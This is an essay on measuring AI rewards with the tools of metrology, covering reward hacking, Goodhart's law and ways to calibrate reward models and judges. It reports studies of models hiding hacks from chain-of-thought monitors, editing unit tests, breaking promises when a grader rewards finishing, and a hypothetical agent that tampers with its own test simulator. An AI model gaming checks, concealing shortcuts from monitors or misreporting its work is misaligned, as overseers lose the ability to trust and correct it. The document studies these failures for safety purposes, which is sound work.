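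Rates of hacking are also measurements, and they depend heavily on the procedure. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted hacks in text games so that a program could detect their use without a judge. The average rate across 12 models was 17.2%. GPT-5.4's rate was 8.5%, compared with 50.0% in BAITBENCH, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 9.5%, compared with 69.4%. The games offered different opportunities to hack, such as a hidden file with the answer. The detector counted any reading of that file as a hack, whether or not the model used the answer.

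These experiments tested finished models. The evidence is mixed on whether training on weak tests teaches a model to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measures hacking as the gap between the rewards from a secure and an insecure verifier. The researchers tried many kinds of reinforcement learning and found that models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. But *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports consistent hacking across a range of open models. Some of its experiments used prompting or earlier training on synthetic documents, which may explain the difference.

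*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks.

### Training against an indication

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes the reasoning reveals a shortcut. A model might write that it will return the expected outputs because it can't fix the bug. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading this text as a promising but imperfect way to oversee AI systems, and warns that it may be fragile. In metrological terms, the measurand is whether the model took a shortcut, and the words in its reasoning are an indication.

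Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

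Suppose the run began with 100 hacks in some number of attempts, and hacks rose by 26%, as those features did. The counts would then be as follows.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Hacks the model did not mention | 11.2 | 45.9 |

Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks the model mentioned fell by about 10%. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. Those words fell to 0.39 times their original count while total hacks rose to 1.26 times theirs, so suspicious words per hack fell to 0.39/1.26, or 31%, of the original rate. The word count had lost more than two-thirds of its sensitivity to hacking, and the word count alone would not have shown this loss.

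Training in this run put direct pressure on the model's reasoning, so the drop in hacking-related language could mean that the model hacked less or only that it mentioned hacking less. In a comparable run, also by Google, the reasoning was no longer visible, presumably to the program that assigned the reward. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

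Anthropic has accidentally put such pressure on models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), more than once, as Redwood Research describes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood Research adds that selecting against the hacking developers observe may just push a model towards kinds they are more likely to miss.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive behind this. Consider an agent that earns extra reward b by breaking a rule and pays a penalty c if a monitor catches it, which happens with probability p. Breaking the rule pays on average whenever

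b > pc.

With b = 2 and c = 10, a violation increases the average reward if the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. Training can increase the reward either by making violations rarer or by making them harder to detect. Baum concludes that better monitors help but don't remove the incentive.

A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when no penalty targets shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment* describes training with an added KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The model still learned to hack, while its reasoning described solving the task properly. A plausible explanation is that the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged the trained model from writing about it.

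Influence quantities are easier to find for a robot's camera than for a judge of text. Engineers already know to suspect glare, shadows and camera angle, and they can measure the effect of angle alone by filming the same attempt with two cameras. Changing one property of a text, such as its length, often changes others, and there is no obvious limit to the properties that might matter. Mahmoud and colleagues found their judges' weaknesses by sorting tens of thousands of errors after training. The KL penalty would be even harder to anticipate, because it is a setting of the training algorithm and appears in neither the text nor the judge's instructions.

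## How optimisation changes measurement error

Before training, a designer could check a reward against careful expert judgements and find, say, that its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. This is a reasonable Type A evaluation, but only of outputs from the untrained policy. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the error raised its score.

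People usually call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when used for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", doesn't explain why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect, which match three ways an error statement can fail.

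| What training does | Why the error statement fails | Kind of Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|
| Selects outputs with favourable errors | It describes all outputs, not the selected ones | Regressional |
| Moves outputs outside the calibrated range | It relies on a relationship that no longer holds | Extremal |
| Changes an influence quantity or the instrument | It treats as fixed or random something the policy now controls | Causal, or adversarial if the policy has goals of its own |

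Manheim and Garrabrant note that the kinds often occur together, but each can do damage alone.

### Selecting favourable errors

In the simplest model, the indication is the true value plus an independent error. The true value and the error are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A program scores n candidates and keeps the one with the highest indication.

The indications have a standard deviation of √2 = 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winner's indication averages 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. True values and errors have equal variance, so each contributes half of this on average, and the winner's error averages 2.29 standard uncertainties.

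A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 either side of the indication, so it misses the true value whenever the error exceeds 1.96 in either direction. If the winner's indication is u, its error is normally distributed with mean u/2 and standard deviation 0.71. Averaging over the possible values of u gives the miss rates below.

| Candidates | Winner's indication | Winner's true value | Winner's error | 95% interval misses |
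|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 67% |

The instrument is as accurate as before. About 950 of the 1,000 intervals still contain the true value, but the option with the highest estimate usually has one of the 50 that don't. Someone who picks that option should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

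A better sensor only partly solves the problem. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.5 instead of 1, the error of the winner among 1,000 candidates still averages 1.45 standard uncertainties. If all the candidates are equally good, the average is 3.24, because they differ only in their measurement errors. This may matter late in training, when a policy's answers to the same prompt have become similar in quality.

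*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, using Bayes' rule. In this example, the correction is to halve the indication and state a standard uncertainty of 0.71. The 95% interval then contains the true value 95% of the time, even for the selected candidate. But the correction depends on knowing how much the true values vary among the candidates, which a designer would have to measure with a better instrument.

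Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection because it shifts the policy gradually rather than keeping a single winner. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to this process. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average is proportional to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. The paper simulates a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Traits that correlated positively with the reward became more common although they did not appear in the reward function, and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

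Measurement error can be such a trait. In the standard normal example, the true value and the error have the same covariance with the indication, so training would at first increase both at the same rate.

A policy can learn to exploit a measurement error only if the error depends on the output. For example, if a judge overrates a certain phrase every time, the policy can learn to use that phrase. When a judge's score varies randomly from run to run, an answer may be scored too high once, but these errors average out over many updates.

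### Leaving the calibrated range

An error statement can also fail when there is no noise for optimisation to select. Suppose the true value of an answer is L − 0.1L² points, where L is its length in hundreds of words. The designer checks answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, fits a straight line to their values, and uses that line, 0.6L + 0.33, as the reward.

| Length in words | True value | Reward | Error |
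|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 1.60 | 1.53 | −0.07 |
| 300 | 2.10 | 2.13 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 6.33 | 6.33 |

The line fits the true value very well at the lengths the designer checked. But the line keeps rising with length, so training favours ever longer answers. The true value peaks at 500 words and falls back to zero at 1,000, where the error is nearly 100 times the largest error found during calibration.

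Manheim and Garrabrant call this "model insufficiency". The omitted curve was too slight to notice in the observed range. They distinguish it from a "change in regime", in which even a correctly learned relationship stops holding beyond some boundary. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for.

*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. In the length example, no amount of data from answers of 100 to 300 words would directly show what happens at 1,000 words. The designer would have to assume that the fitted curve continues or test answers of that length.

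### Changing an influence quantity or the instrument

The robot whose gripper can block the camera's view might do so by chance in 1% of early attempts, adding 5 points to the score each time. The average contribution is then 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An uncertainty budget could reasonably include both figures, and it would be correct for the untrained robot. But if the robot learns to block the view every time, the contribution becomes 5 points, ten times the budgeted standard uncertainty.

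Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar pattern as the "cobra effect". The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In the formal version, a regulator chooses a metric, and an agent then finds a cause of that metric that was unobserved or constant at the time. In metrological terms, this cause is an influence quantity that nobody varied during calibration.

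A policy may also be able to alter the instrument. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so the code still passes.

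Loosening the thresholds and modifying the simulator are different failures. Loosening the thresholds actually reduces the number of outages, so it would be rewarded even if outages were counted perfectly. The designer wanted a safe grid but specified the wrong quantity. Modifying the simulator damages the instrument, so its earlier calibration no longer applies.

### When large errors are not rare enough

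The selection example assumed normally distributed errors, which are very rarely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. For such an error X,

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what this does to the KL penalty on drift from a model's original behaviour. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence,

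D = Σ P(x) ln[P(x) / Q(x)],

where P(x) is the new policy's probability of output x and Q(x) is the original policy's.

An invented example shows why heavy tails are a problem. Suppose the original policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t², for t ≥ 1. A new policy produces such errors with probability 10/t and is otherwise unchanged. Its average reward is higher by about 10 points or more, since t × 10/t = 10.

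| Threshold t | Original probability | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

The divergence shrinks as the errors grow. When t is a million, 99,999 answers in 100,000 come from the same distribution as before, so the average true value barely changes even though the average reward rises sharply. If the error were standard normal, raising its average by 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50.

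Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind exists for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean. They also show that heavy tails can undermine simply selecting outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected outputs falls back towards the overall average as the threshold rises, because extreme scores then almost always come from extreme errors.

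El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the outcome of optimisation depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

It is unclear how often rewards have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, would score very highly. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and the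 researchers expect that some future rewards could be worse.

A pass/fail reward is bounded, so it can't have heavy tails. This rules out enormous errors but not wrong passes, and a policy can get a wrong pass every time without learning anything useful.

### The rise and fall of the true value

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised against the proxies, and recorded the gold model's score.

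With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the change in the gold score closely followed

- R = d(α − βd) when they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score
- R = d(α − β ln d) when they used reinforcement learning.

The coefficients differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how quickly it disappears. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the first formula peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. Choosing the best of n answers gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 150 answers and the return to zero at about 24 million.

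The standard normal example has no such peak. The winner's true value is roughly 0.9d for both 16 and 1,000 candidates, so it keeps rising as d increases. Selecting among candidates with independent normal errors would therefore explain a gap between the proxy and gold scores, but not a fall in the gold score. A fall needs an additional cause, such as a relationship that no longer holds outside the calibrated range.

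A more recent experiment shows the same rise and fall. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. A complete set of tests, which did not affect training, provided the gold score. In the main run, the proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

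Beigi and colleagues did not fit Gao's formulas, and they used tests with deliberate loopholes rather than a learned reward model. Their result supports the general shape of the curve but provides little evidence about the formulas.

### Which rewards are safe to optimise

Could a designer find a proxy that never leads training astray? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

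J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. In other words, the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as each room is either cleaned or not, with nothing in between. Omitting the kitchen can then give two policies the same score when one is better, but it never reverses their order.

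The guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans anything else, while policy B cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives A 0.6 and B 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. The proof uses the fact that a policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that don't depend on history. For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable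 proxy always exists.

For metrology, this means that almost any error that can change the ranking of policies makes hacking possible, however small the standard uncertainty. But the theorem doesn't establish how much true value could be lost or whether training will find the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the only misranked policy is an excellent one with a low proxy score, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change.

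*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to ordinary calibration. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. The proxy can therefore be wrong about many things and still be acceptable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

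Marklund and colleagues ask how much a reward must tell a very capable agent about what its designer wants. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest average proxy reward. The proxy depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it in advance. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold s, which lies between the value of uninformed behaviour and the much lower value of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

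(1/p) × [s log₂(s/ε) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here ε is the average true reward from pursuing the best arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. For each outcome, there is some average chance that a capable agent could bring it about by trying, and p is the highest of these chances.

With s = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That much information would be easy to supply, so the result is alarming only if ε or p is far smaller. Marklund and colleagues think such small values are realistic. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of safe outcomes as contingencies. But specifying an outcome completely could take far more information than steering an agent towards any safe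 outcome, so the practical size of the bound is debatable.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether a nearly identical blackout is bad. A second version allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but rewards must still be independent between groups. Neither version covers a designer who keeps correcting the reward as the agent acts. Marklund and colleagues also leave open what happens with systems that stop training before deployment, as most language models do.

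### Whether trained models aim at the score

On Turner's account of reward, a policy can benefit from measurement errors without representing the score. A policy that represents its grader and tries to satisfy it is a harder problem, because it can look for new errors when the old ones disappear.

A model that serves the developer and one that serves the grader act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so behaviour in ordinary training doesn't show which kind a model is. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, from the testing organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other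 set reversed these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then compared how the copies wrote code.

The opposing preferences are necessary. A model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks might assume that users like them too, and use them to please users. Højmark and colleagues measured the difference as

Δ = ln[q₁/(1 − q₁)] − ln[q₂/(1 − q₂)],

where q₁ is how often a model uses a style when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't, and q₂ is how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The method mostly gave the right answer on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, though the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

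A further test compared four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear in short Python problems and in a task about keeping promises, but smaller and mixed in two other evaluations.

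In the promise task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. This time, the documents presented finishing the job and honesty as competing goals.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

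The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it learned from the documents. It became honest mainly when it believed honesty would score well. This is fairly strong evidence that training made its behaviour depend on the grader, but it comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

Two models that Redwood Research had trained on unit tests showed a similar pattern. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one coding-style test, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points.

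Beigi and colleagues examined what a model learns before it starts to hack. At regular intervals during training, they gave the model finished programs and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how the tests might be exploited. Two other language models graded the replies. The ability to judge correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27, the ability to predict test results at step 47, and reasoning about loopholes at step 103. Sustained hacking began only at step 164.

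Copies of the model from near step 180 were trained further with different rewards. When two of the three loopholes were closed, hacking moved to whichever one remained, which accounted for 85–91% of all hacks. Training a copy on the complete tests instead reduced its hacking rate from 40% to 3% but hardly changed its score on the questions about loopholes. When the faulty tests were restored after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps.

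An error rate measured just before the faulty tests were reintroduced would have been reassuringly low, because the model had stopped exploiting the loopholes even though it retained what it had learned about them.

A model that knows how to exploit a test may not aim to do so. Beigi and colleagues point out that it could use the same knowledge to satisfy both the tests and the user. Højmark and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about what a model aims for, because the grader's wishes conflict with someone else's. Beigi and colleagues' experiment shows how quickly errors can move when someone repairs only part of the instrument, but it covers only programming, and only loopholes that the researchers already knew about.

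### When optimisation still helps

A reward can remain useful as its error grows. In the standard normal example, the winner's true value averages 1.25 with 16 candidates, 2.29 with 1,000 and 3.44 with a million. The indicated improvement is twice the true improvement, but the true value does rise. Someone who only wants the best available answer can still choose by score, provided they don't treat the score as an estimate of the answer's true value.

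Kwa and colleagues prove a version of this for training with a KL penalty. If the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without bound. The doubtful condition is independence, which fails if, for example, the flashiest answers are also the least accurate. Kwa and colleagues say that real rewards seem to violate it.

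Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law. However low the limit on how much information a reward can carry, optimising some reward within that limit weakly enough gives better results than uninformed behaviour. The theorem assumes that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. A designer can't use it to choose a reward or to work out how much optimisation is too much.

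The length example shows that a reward can be useful even when its error is large. At 500 words, the error is already more than 12 times the largest one found during calibration, yet training has reached the best possible answer. If training continues to 600 words, the reward rises by another 0.6 points, but the true value falls by 0.1.

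## Calibration, reference values and protection of the instrument

An instrument can be accurate in one range and badly wrong in another, as the straight-line reward for answer length was. Laboratories therefore check their instruments against a more accurate reference, state the conditions under which the check holds, and repeat it. Reward designers could borrow most of these routines, but the hard part is finding a more accurate reference to check the reward against.

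### Calibration and traceability

OIML defines calibration as an operation in two steps. The first is to compare the instrument's indications with measurement standards, which are references with stated values and uncertainties. The second is to use that comparison to work out how to get a measurement result from an indication. If a thermometer reads 20.3 °C in a bath at 20.0 °C and 50.3 °C in one at 50.0 °C, the second step might be to subtract 0.3 °C from every reading in between.

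Adjustment, unlike calibration, changes the instrument so that it gives the right readings. OIML notes that an instrument usually needs a new calibration afterwards. Retraining a reward model on fresh comparisons is an adjustment. It may well reduce the errors, but the old error figures no longer apply, and nobody knows how much the errors have changed until they check the model again.

A measurement result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations relates it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. For example, a workshop might check its micrometer against gauge blocks that a laboratory has compared with more accurate blocks, which a national institute has measured with a laser.

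For a reward model, the chain might run from the model to its raters, from the raters to a panel of experts, and from the experts to what the designer wants. Suppose the standard uncertainties of those links are 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 points on some scale. If they are independent, the total is

√(0.3² + 0.5² + 1.0²) = 1.16 points.

A developer who tests the model only against held-out ratings sees the 0.3. The links nearest the reference usually contribute the least uncertainty in the workshop's chain, but in the model's chain the top link contributes the most, and people are least likely to check it.

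A measurement can be traceable without a unit like the metre. OIML allows an ordinal quantity to be traceable to a measurement procedure, and some vaccines are measured in International Units, which the World Health Organization defines by assigning a value to a reference material. So a developer could legitimately trace scores to a stock of reference answers with agreed grades. Scores from different laboratories would then be comparable, although the agreed grades could still be poor guides to helpfulness. OIML also warns that a traceable result can still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its purpose.

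### Operating conditions and drift

An instrument's rated operating conditions must hold for it to perform as designed. These conditions generally include ranges for the quantity being measured and for any influence quantities. A kitchen scale might be rated for loads from 5 grams to 5 kilograms at temperatures between 10 and 40 °C.

A reward model's rated conditions could similarly list the languages, subjects and answer lengths on which somebody has checked it. They should probably also name the policies that generated the answers used in those checks, since two answers of the same length on the same subject can differ in ways no short list covers.

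Drift is a gradual change in an instrument's indications caused by changes in the instrument itself. The OIML definition excludes the effects of changes in the measured quantity or in any recognised influence quantity. By this definition, a reward model with frozen weights cannot drift. If its errors grow during training, the cause is a change in the policy.

Human raters can drift as they get tired or become used to a style. A judge model that a developer rents from another company can also drift, because the provider can change the model's behaviour while keeping its name. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists silent updates by an upstream provider as one cause of failures in deployed AI systems.

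Drift in the judge and changes in the policy need different checks. A developer can detect drift by having the judge regrade the same 200 answers every week, much as a laboratory remeasures its check standards. A frozen reward model would always pass this check. To detect a change in the policy, the developer needs fresh answers and somebody to grade them independently.

Laboratories often recalibrate at fixed intervals, such as once a year. A reward would need intervals based on how much the policy has changed. In the programming experiment by Beigi and colleagues, hacking resumed so soon after the faulty tests returned that a check every 100 training steps could have come too late.

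### Reference materials that behave like real samples

Medical laboratories call a reference material commutable if the results of two measurement procedures have the same relationship for that material as for routine samples. A non-commutable material does not represent the samples the laboratories measure.

Suppose a hospital measures cholesterol with a quick method and a national laboratory uses a slower, more accurate one. The two methods agree on fresh blood. The hospital calibrates its method with processed serum to which the national laboratory has assigned a value of 5.0 units. A preservative in the serum affects only the quick method, which reads 5.5. The hospital therefore scales all its readings down by a factor of 5.0/5.5, and a patient whose true value is 5.0 gets a result of 4.5. The calibration has introduced an error into a method that had none, even though the assigned value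 was correct.

For a reward model, the fixed test set is the reference material and the policy's current answers are the routine samples. The two procedures are the reward model and, for example, a panel of experts. Suppose the experts and the model both give the test answers an average of 6 out of 10, but late in training the experts give the policy's answers 5 and the model gives them 8. The test set is no longer commutable, because it still shows no average error while the model scores the policy's answers 3 points higher than the experts do.

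Even before training, high agreement on a test set may mean little if the set contains few of the answers that matter. Robometer, for example, had good overall accuracy but performed near chance on wrong drawers.

In a hospital laboratory, a reference material that is commutable this year will probably be commutable next year if it stays stable, because patients' blood doesn't change in response to the cholesterol method. But when a model is trained on a reward, the routine samples are the model's own outputs, and training shifts them away from the reference material and towards answers that the reward scores too highly.

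A developer can test for this by regularly drawing answers from the current policy and having both procedures grade them. The sample should include the answers with the highest rewards, because training will make those more common. A random sample can miss a new trick. If 1% of answers use it, there is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that 200 random answers will contain no example.

### Where a reference value could come from

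OIML describes a reference value as a basis for comparison, usually with an uncertainty of its own. It can come from a material, a device, a reference procedure or a comparison of standards. A reward has no physical standard, but there are three plausible sources for its reference value.

**Expert panels.** Experts can spend an hour on an answer that a rater judges in a minute, looking up its claims and running its code. Because they are expensive, they can grade only a small sample. They also often disagree, and some of that disagreement reflects definitional uncertainty, which adding more experts won't remove. Experts can also lack the necessary evidence. A panel of roboticists watching the original camera view might have misjudged the hovering gripper too.

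**Stronger judges.** A more capable model can grade thousands of answers overnight, which is why the rubric study used a panel of them as its reference. The main risk is that the judge being tested and the reference make the same mistakes. Suppose the reference is right 80% of the time. A judge that was always right would agree with it only 80% of the time, while a judge that made exactly the same mistakes would always agree. Ranking judges by agreement would then put the worse one first. If a developer trains a policy against the stronger judge, that judge is also no longer an independent reference, because the policy can learn to exploit its errors.

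**Delayed outcomes.** For some tasks, the designer can wait to see whether the program crashed in its first year or whether the patient recovered. Such outcomes can be much closer to the measurand than anyone's opinion of the answer. But they often arrive long after training has produced a different policy, and many things besides the answer affect them. If better medical advice raised the recovery rate from 80% to 82%, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Outcomes can also be proxies. A patient may recover despite bad advice, and a user who returns to a chatbot every day may be dependent on it rather than well served by it.

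Developers can also build cases whose answers they already know, as Luo and colleagues did when they used a simulator's record of the middle drawer. Such cases give very accurate reference values, but they may not be commutable with real ones.

A sensible approach would chain several of these sources. A few delayed outcomes could show how far to trust the experts, the experts could check a stronger judge, and the judge could check the reward on a large sample of current answers. Each step saves money but adds uncertainty.

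### Equal accuracy, different measurements

Without a good reference, a developer might train two reward models and check whether they agree. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) explains why equal scores on a test set are not enough to show that they do, and proposes a property called measurement stability. A learned measurement is stable if every legitimate way of carrying out the same learning process gives equivalent values for the same observations, wherever the quantity keeps its meaning. Legitimate variations include retraining, collecting new data and using different sensors.

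An invented example with two learned thermometers shows the problem.

| True temperature | Thermometer A | Thermometer B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 9 °C | 11 °C | −2 °C |
| 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 0 °C |
| 30 °C | 31 °C | 29 °C | 2 °C |

A and B both have a mean squared error of 2/3 and a mean error of zero, so the usual test scores do not distinguish them. But A exaggerates changes in temperature and B understates them, so a user who switched from A to B on a hot day would see the reading drop by two degrees.

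Žliobaitė found a pattern of this kind in a public set of real air-quality readings. Two linear models each estimated temperature from two shared humidity readings and two chemical sensors of their own. One model's chemical sensors were nominally for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, the other's for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Žliobaitė trained both models on the first 60% of the readings and tested them on the last 20%, skipping the 20% in between so that the sensors had time to change.

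The two models had comparable errors on the test data. Their stated uncertainties were about equally reliable, and noise in the inputs degraded both at a similar rate. Yet the difference between their estimates varied systematically with the true temperature.

Žliobaitė concludes that when two legitimate models disagree like this, the measurement is not well defined, and nobody can call one model valid and the other invalid. That seems too strong for temperature, because the data set includes real temperature readings that could show which model is more accurate in each range. The conclusion fits helpfulness better, because there may be no such readings for it. The experiment is also small, with two simple models and one data set.

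Metrologists have a related test called compatibility. Two results are compatible if they differ by less than some chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of their difference. If A and B each have a stated standard uncertainty of 0.5 °C, and these are independent, the difference has an uncertainty of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 °C. At 30 °C they differ by 2 °C, or 2.8 times that, so they fail the test if the chosen multiple is 2. According to OIML, such a failure means either that a measurement was wrong, for instance because somebody underestimated its uncertainty, or that the measured quantity changed. The test only works if the reward models come with stated uncertainties, which they usually don't.

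Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error. Žliobaitė points out that models can agree and still be inaccurate. Two reward models that learned from the same raters, for example, may share those raters' biases.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing two reward functions number by number can be misleading, because rewards that differ by a potential-based bonus or a positive scale factor lead to the same best policy. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021), removes both kinds of difference first. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, with

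C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random from fixed distributions. Any potential-based bonus cancels out of this expression. The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, which removes differences of scale. The distance is then

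D = √[(1 − ρ)/2].

It is 0 for rewards that are equivalent on those moves and 1 for exact opposites. The choice of moves matters for the same reason that the choice of test set does.

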